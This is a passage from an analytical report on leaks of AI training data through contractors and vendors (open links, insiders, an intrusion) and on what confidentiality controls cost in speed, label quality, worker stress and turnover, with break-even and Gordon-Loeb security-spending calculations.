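The project also put other companies' secrets at risk. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential details before uploading a file and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based "scrubbing" tool. This leaves the contractor to decide what is confidential, though the employer usually has the right to decide. If an analyst deletes a takeover target's name from a valuation spreadsheet, the figures may still identify the company. And if the tool runs on OpenAI's servers, as ChatGPT does, the analyst has to send OpenAI the unedited file to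 have it cleaned. A lab that wants its own documents protected should at least ask contributors for proof that they have the right to share the work.

In September 2025, the data vendor Scale AI sued Mercor, alleging that a former employee stole documents while still at Scale and being recruited by Mercor. If the allegation is true, this is the case closest to what labs fear, because the documents were headed to a direct competitor, although Mercor sells data rather than training models. Promptly closing leavers' accounts wouldn't have helped, since the employee allegedly took the files before leaving, but an alert on unusual downloads might have.

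### OpenAI contractors and ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media, where Cox works, reported that OpenAI contractors read people's ChatGPT conversations. Somebody had leaked internal documents and real user prompts to Cox. OpenAI had shown the conversations to the contractors intentionally, so that earlier disclosure wasn't a leak from its point of view.

Project Lily's filter and hidden usernames protect users, but they don't keep the project secret. For that, OpenAI would have had to stop anyone working on the prompts from talking to a reporter. Giving each worker fewer documents would have limited what Cox could see, but some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, so a reporter can look for a second source.

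Users learned from the leak that strangers may read what they type and that the filter sometimes misses personal details. They had reason to know this, even if OpenAI might have wanted an NDA strict enough to frighten the leaker into silence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* followed the news with advice on how users could protect themselves. A lab that had explained the practice prominently from the start would have had less to lose from a leak.

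Meta had already had a similar problem. Smith (2025) reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that contract workers reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbots saw private information, including users' real names.

### The cases by route and control

| Case | Route | Controls known to be in place | What would most likely have stopped it | What followed |
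|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's documents, June 2025 | Open links | Codenames; some anonymising | Named log-ins | Scale restricted its documents |
| Surge AI's safety guidelines, July 2025 | Open link | Client's name left out | Named log-ins | Surge took the document down |
| Surge AI's website list, July 2025 | Open folder | Unknown | A company-wide ban on public links | Surge took it down; questions about copyright |
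| Scale AI v. Mercor, September 2025 (alleged) | An employee copied files | Unknown | Perhaps an alert on downloads | Lawsuit |
| OpenAI's request for past work, January 2026 | Unknown; probably an insider | Unknown | Unclear | Press coverage |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Intrusion | Many labs used their own platforms | A delay before installing updates; cancelling keys at once | Meta left; at least seven class actions |
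| Stagecraft spreadsheet, March 2026 | Open link; a contractor also talked | Codename | Named log-ins, for the spreadsheet only | No public response |
| Project Lily, September 2026 | A worker talked | Filter; usernames hidden | Probably nothing | Advice to users in the press |

Blocking public links, a single setting in a document service, would have prevented four of the eight leaks at almost no cost and without guarded rooms or fingerprinting codes. A lab reviewing a vendor's security should probably spend the first few minutes checking for public links.

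### What the record leaves out

The list is a poor guide to how common each route is, because reporters find some leaks much more easily than others. A reporter can confirm a leak through an open link by clicking on it. When a worker sells a rubric to a rival, both the worker and the buyer have good reason to keep quiet. If vendors had 100 leaks through open links and 100 secret sales, and the press learned of 20% of the open links and 1% of the sales, the public record would show 20 open links and one sale.

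Scale and Surge closed public access to their documents only after reporters asked about them or published stories. Nothing suggests that either company had noticed the exposure on its own. Other vendors may well have open documents that no reporter has looked for.

The record also omits leaks that a control prevented. None of the eight cases clearly comes from a supervised office that bans phones. Such offices may prevent leaks, but the absence could also be chance. If they handled a tenth of all projects and did nothing to prevent leaks, there would still be a 43% chance (0.9^8) of finding none among eight cases. American reporters may also have fewer contacts among office annotators in India or Kenya than among freelancers in the United States. Comparing the controls properly would require knowing how many projects used each one and how many of those leaked, and only the vendors could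 supply those figures.

The largest unknown is whether any rival lab gained from these leaks. No public evidence shows a lab training on the leaked material, but outsiders can hardly ever tell whether a leak helped a rival. A lab that read about a fault in Google's manuals and then fixed it in its own chatbot would look the same as a lab that found the fault by itself. Even if outsiders could always tell, finding no example in eight leaks would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 31% of leaks helping a rival.

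Access logs would help, but people can open a public link without signing in, so even a complete log may list only anonymous visits. A trade secret lawsuit is probably the best chance of an answer, because a court can order the other side to hand over its messages and files. Scale's case against Mercor could produce such evidence about two vendors, if it doesn't settle first.

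## What the controls cost in speed and data quality

Confidentiality controls cost money even if a leak would never have helped a rival. They can also slow the work, make the labels worse and drive workers away. No published study seems to measure any of these effects directly for frontier AI data work, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from companies that mostly label images, a crowd platform, and research on monitoring in ordinary workplaces.

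A vendor could get direct evidence fairly cheaply by giving a virtual desktop to a random half of the workers on a project, leaving the rest on managed laptops, and comparing how long their tasks take. If task times typically vary by about half their average, 1,600 tasks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5% slowdown. The vendor would need more tasks if each worker does many of them, because one person's times tend to be similar.

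### Delay and waiting

A virtual desktop adds a delay to everything the worker does, because each mouse movement has to reach the remote computer and the new picture has to come back. In a 1993 experiment, Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had people point at targets on a screen with different amounts of delay. At 225 milliseconds, the longest delay they tried, people took 64% longer to hit a target and made about three times as many errors as they did with almost no delay. The delay added more time when the target was small or far away.

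Data workers could realistically face such delays. Nairobi is about 12,000 kilometres from the data centres in Virginia, and light in optical fibre takes about 120 milliseconds to make the round trip, excluding processing time. A vendor can shorten the delay by running the remote computers closer to the workers, if the lab allows its data to be stored there.

The delay slows a project more when more of the work involves pointing with a cursor. If it makes pointing take 30% longer, someone who traces outlines in photographs and spends 60% of their time pointing will take 18% longer overall. A lawyer who writes rubrics and spends 5% of their time pointing will take 1.5% longer, although typing with a visible lag is tiring too.

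Logging in takes up a larger share of the lawyer's working time. Ten minutes spent passing the identity check and starting the remote computer would be 2% of an eight-hour office shift but 8% of a two-hour session at home. Workers also wait for managers to grant access, a delay that Scale AI's contractors said the company's open links avoided.

The lab pays for time lost to the controls only if it pays by the hour. Workers paid a fixed amount per picture earn less per hour when the controls slow them down, and may respond by hurrying or leaving.

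### Labelling without knowing why

Guidelines can't cover every case, and a worker who knows what the data is for can sometimes fill the gaps sensibly. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) is a study of data annotation based on 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork at annotation companies in Bulgaria and Argentina.

At the Bulgarian company, a team marked damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client. Annotators chose the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage, and classified its type and severity. Only the company's founder, called Eva in the study, had any idea what the work was for. She believed the client was building an app for reporting damage to insurers or car rental firms. Ali, who briefed the annotators and checked their pictures every day, didn't know what it was for.

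Eva said that errors came less from laziness than from people misunderstanding the requirements or interpreting them differently. She gave the example of deciding exactly where a scratch is and how serious it is. When the outlines were inconsistent, Ali called the annotators into the office and worked with them for a few hours.

The purpose could plausibly matter, because an insurer estimating a repair bill needs to know whether a door has to be replaced, whereas a rental firm may care about any scratch that wasn't there last week. But Miceli and colleagues didn't count errors or test whether explaining the purpose would have reduced them. Ali said that clients' instructions normally contained everything the team needed. He also said he didn't ask about the purpose, so it isn't clear that secrecy kept him from knowing it. The client did consider its labels a strategic advantage and asked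 the researchers not to publish the details.

A team in Argentina had to guess both the purpose of a task and its rules. A potential client gave the team video of a petrol station and asked it to count and classify the vehicles, but supplied no categories. The annotators started with five, added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they worked, and wondered whether ambulances needed a category of their own. A quality analyst said they tried to imagine what the client would value most. A sentence about what the client wanted to learn from the video might have settled most of these questions.

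*The Data-Production Dispositif* describes another project in Argentina where an NDA limited what managers could explain. The client wanted to train software to recognise fake identity documents, so workers at a company called Alamo photographed their own and their relatives' documents, then made altered versions. Some were uneasy about the request, and their managers had to persuade them that nobody would use the documents for anything bad, without revealing much about the client's idea. Alamo's workers also told the researchers that they would understand their work and perform better if they knew more about clients and their products. This is their opinion rather than a measured improvement, but they are in a good position to judge.

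A vendor can often explain the purpose of the work without naming the client. On one platform in the same study, trainers told workers that they were teaching self-driving cars, so a worker named Cecilia could explain why it mattered to label a police car as a police car.

### Errors that more workers won't fix

Labs and vendors usually deal with mistakes by having several people label the same item. If each worker is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three workers is right 99.3% of the time. If missing context lowers each worker's accuracy to 90%, the majority is right only 97.2% of the time. Using five workers raises that to 99.1%, but it takes two-thirds more labour and exposes each item to two more people.

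This remedy fails if the missing context leads everyone to make the same mistake. One of the Indian annotators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed described a client that rejected his team's work because they hadn't separated dry grass from gravel at the roadside, a distinction the original guidelines hadn't mentioned. Five annotators following those guidelines would have agreed on the same wrong labels.

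The same annotator knew that the images were for self-driving cars and thought some of the rework was pointless. He argued that where a fence ran along the road, the car would never get close enough for the difference between grass and gravel to matter. His superiors dismissed this as laziness. He may have been wrong about what the client needed, but telling workers the purpose of a task has little value if nobody considers the objections they base on it.

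Restrictions on communication can also block corrections. *The Data-Production Dispositif* describes Venezuelan platform workers with limited English who wrote each other guides in Spanish and warned each other about tasks with faulty checks. Some of these guides would breach an NDA. A vendor that bans them without translating its English guidelines may keep the guidelines confidential but leave some workers unable to follow them.

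Answers come slowly even through official channels. At the Argentine company in the petrol station project, a reviewer took difficult cases to the team leader, who passed them to quality assurance, which could ask the client. If the client's identity is secret, somebody also has to remove clues to it from the answer. Workers with a daily target can't wait long, so they will guess or ask in the unofficial WhatsApp group, where the vendor can't control what they share.

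### An experiment with a hidden purpose

The closest experiment to a codenamed project is Chandler and Kapelner's *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012). They hired 2,471 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 1,318 in the United States and 1,153 in India, to click on the centres of cells in medical images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. They earned ten cents for the first image and nine cents for the second, with the rate falling to two cents for as many more as they wanted to do.

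Chandler and Kapelner randomly divided the workers into three groups. They thanked the first group and told it that the work would help researchers identify tumour cells. They told the second group only that it was labelling "objects of interest", which is much like working under a codename. They gave the third group no explanation either, and told it in advance that its labels would be thrown away.

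| | Told about the cancer research | Told no purpose | Told the work would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average pay per hour | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Hiding the task's purpose mainly reduced how many images workers labelled. The informed group labelled about 5.7 images per recruit, counting those who did not take part, against 4.7 for the group told no purpose. Informed workers also accepted slightly lower hourly pay, because more of them kept working as the rate fell.

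Labeling quality hardly depended on whether workers knew the purpose of the task. When Chandler and Kapelner compared individual images, the informed group was 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the group told no purpose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The workers who expected their labels to be discarded were 7.2 points less accurate. They knew that nobody would check their work, so they had little reason to be careful. For a vendor, this suggests that convincing workers that somebody will use their labels matters more than telling them who will use them.

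The results may not apply to expert projects. Clicking on cells for a few cents is very different from writing legal problems at $50 an hour, and someone who needs the income may not quit because of a codename. The informed group was also thanked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the purpose from that of being thanked. Helping cancer researchers is also an unusually good cause. A laid-off lawyer who learns that the project is meant to automate legal work might do less of it, or refuse. Hiding the purpose could then increase output, although the vendor would be deceiving its workers more than protecting a secret from rivals.

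### What monitoring does to workers

Research on monitoring covers far more people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. Both report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

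| Correlation between monitoring and | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 overall; 0.11 on the main task | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Breaking workplace rules | No separate figure | 0.09 |

These effects are small. With a correlation of 0.19, a randomly chosen monitored worker has about a 61% chance of being more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, where 50% would mean no difference. A larger version of the analysis, published by Ravid's group in 2022, also linked monitoring to stress but, unlike the first, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

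The reason for the monitoring may affect performance. In the 2020 analysis, monitoring for administrative or safety reasons had a correlation of 0.20 with performance on the main task, compared with −0.05 for monitoring without a stated purpose. The margins of error overlap slightly, so the difference isn't conclusive, but a vendor can easily explain that it takes screenshots to protect documents and catch false billing. Ravid and colleagues also found better attitudes when employers monitored more openly and less invasively. The monitoring was stressful regardless of its purpose.

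Existing studies of monitoring probably apply poorly to expert work. According to the review *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, monitoring seems to increase motivation mainly in simple, repetitive tasks, and there is too little evidence on complex ones. Inventing a hard problem in soil science is more complex than marking cars in photographs. An expert may spend 20 minutes thinking without touching the keyboard, and software that counts activity would record this as idle time. If the vendor pays by recorded activity, the expert has a reason to start typing sooner, even if the resulting problem is worse.

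The correlation between monitoring and rule-breaking raises doubts about whether monitoring deters leaks, but it doesn't show that monitored workers leak more. The rule-breaking includes behaviour such as loafing and mistreating colleagues, and employers may install monitoring because they already have a problem. Still, Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers who take monitoring as a sign of distrust may retaliate, and on a project with thousands of people, a single worker could cause a leak.

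They also found signs that performance targets worsen the effects on stress and satisfaction. The annotation firms in India combine the two and commonly raise the daily target as soon as most annotators can meet it.

### Workers who leave

None of this research shows how many data workers quit because of confidentiality controls. Wang and colleagues connect the short stays of Indian annotators to pay and poor career prospects. One industry expert said that annotators employed directly in his company's US offices had stayed for more than three years, while those hired through third parties kept changing. The terms of employment probably affect how long annotators stay much more than controls such as blocking USB drives.

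Controls can still make those career prospects worse. Some annotators wanted experience with different projects and techniques because they thought it would help them find their next job. A client-isolated pool may give them less variety, and an NDA may stop them from describing what they did.

Replacing office annotators takes fairly little training. New annotators in India usually get about two weeks of initial training, which is 3% of their time if they stay 15 months. If stricter controls shortened the average stay to 12 months, that share would rise to 4%. Scarce specialists, such as Finnish-speaking cardiologists, are harder for a vendor to replace.

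Departures also make leaks more likely, because every replacement is another person who has seen the guidelines. A control that drives people away therefore reduces the overall risk only if it prevents more leaks than the added turnover causes. In an office with 500 positions, assuming the same 0.1% chance of leaking per person as before, shortening the average stay from 15 months to 12 raises the chance of at least one leak over three years from 82% to 86%.

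### How controls can improve the data

Monitoring may still pay for itself by catching fraud, as Insightful claims in its marketing. If 4% of billed hours on a $25 million project are false and monitoring prevents three-quarters of them, the vendor saves $750,000. The data may also improve. When a worker pastes in a chatbot's answers, the lab pays an expert's rate for text it could have generated itself, and nobody has checked the qualifications of someone working through a rented account.

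Secure offices have a better-supported advantage in data quality. The machine learning practitioners interviewed for *The Data-Production Dispositif* had all used both crowd platforms and outsourcing companies, and they agreed that platforms were cheaper but companies delivered higher quality. They attributed the quality to teams that stayed largely the same throughout a project and to direct communication with project managers, which let them give feedback and correct the work. In an office, a new annotator can also watch an experienced one, and a supervisor can explain a confidential rule aloud without sending a document.

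This doesn't show that guards and phone bans improve labels, because the companies also differ from platforms in pay, training and supervision, which an office could offer without the added security. But if a lab is already paying for an office to get better data, adding security may cost it relatively little.

### When a control pays for itself

Suppose a project employs 1,000 workers at $50 an hour for 500 hours each, a total of $25 million. A control that makes the same work take 5% longer costs $1.25 million. If a leak would cost the lab $10 million, the control has to reduce the probability of a leak by 1.25 ÷ 10, or 12.5 percentage points, to break even. In general:

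required fall in probability = (workers × hourly pay × hours × slowdown) ÷ cost of a leak

| What changes | Cost of the control | Cost of a leak | Required fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.25 million | $10 million | 12.5 points |
| Slowdown of 1% | $250,000 | $10 million | 2.5 points |
| Slowdown of 10% | $2.5 million | $10 million | 25 points |
| A more damaging leak | $1.25 million | $50 million | 2.5 points |
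| A minor leak | $1.25 million | $1 million | Impossible |
| Experts at $200 an hour | $5 million | $10 million | 50 points |
| Annotators at $1.70 an hour | $42,500 | $10 million | 0.4 points |

The last row uses what Alamo paid in 2019. Vendors charge clients more than they pay workers, so the real cost would be higher, but the contrast would remain. Strict controls are affordable where labour is cheap and most expensive for experts, whose prompts and rubrics labs most want to protect.

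A control can cut the chance of a leak by the required 12.5 points only if that chance was at least 12.5% to begin with. If each of the 1,000 workers has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Reducing it by 12.5 points means making each worker about 29% less likely to leak, which seems possible. If each worker has only a 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 9.5%, and even a perfect control wouldn't be worth $1.25 million. Nobody has measured which figure is closer, so a lab can't yet tell whether an expensive control is worth its price.

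The case for cheap controls is clearer. If replacing open links with named log-ins takes each worker 15 minutes over the whole project, the total cost is $12,500. The change would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of a $10 million leak by an eighth of a percentage point.

A fuller calculation would include the loss from worse data and the savings from preventing fraud. If the control makes the $25 million dataset 2% less useful, that adds $500,000 to the cost, and the required fall rises to 17.5 points. If the control also prevents $750,000 of false billing, the figure drops to 10 points. The result is sensitive to small changes in quality, which are the hardest to measure.

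A 5% slowdown also delays the work by about nine days, since 500 hours at 20 hours a week take 25 weeks. A lab racing to release a model before a competitor might care more about this delay than about the $1.25 million. A vendor could avoid the delay by hiring 5% more people, but more people would then know the secret.

### How much protection to buy

The break-even calculation tests one control at a time. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked in 2002 how much a firm should spend on security overall. In a simplified version of their model, *v* is the probability of a breach without extra spending, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *S*(*z*) is the probability that remains after the firm spends *z*. The firm's expected gain is

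[*v* − *S*(*z*)] × *L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending on security always helps, but that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The firm should therefore stop when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar, which can leave considerable risk.

For example, with suitable numbers, one of the formulas they considered becomes *S*(*z*) = *v* ÷ (1 + *z*), with *z* in millions of dollars. For the project above, *v* is 63% and *L* is $10 million. The first million spent halves the probability of a leak to about 32% and saves an expected $3.2 million. The second reduces it to 21% and saves just over $1 million, and the third saves only about half a million. The best amount to spend is roughly $1.5 million, which leaves a 25% chance of a leak. If *v* is 9.5%, even the first dollar saves only 95 cents, so the lab should buy nothing at this price.

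For two broad families of such formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its expected loss. The project's expected loss is $6.3 million, so the limit is about $2.3 million. The best amount in the example is well below that.

The limit does not hold for every formula that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they had left open. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed one for which a firm should spend up to half of its expected loss. Real controls may not follow smooth formulas. For example, guarding half a room protects nothing, while turning off public links prevents many leaks for almost no money. The 37% rule is more useful for questioning a very large security budget than for setting a precise one.

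Another assumption in the model is that whoever pays for security bears the loss. A vendor whose contract caps its liability at $400,000 has much less at stake than the lab. At the same 63% risk, its expected payment is about $250,000, and its first dollar of security spending would save it 25 cents. Mercor's loss of Meta's business shows that a vendor can lose more than its liability cap, so it has some reason to spend on security anyway. But a lab that wants $1.5 million worth of protection will probably have to pay for it or negotiate a higher cap.
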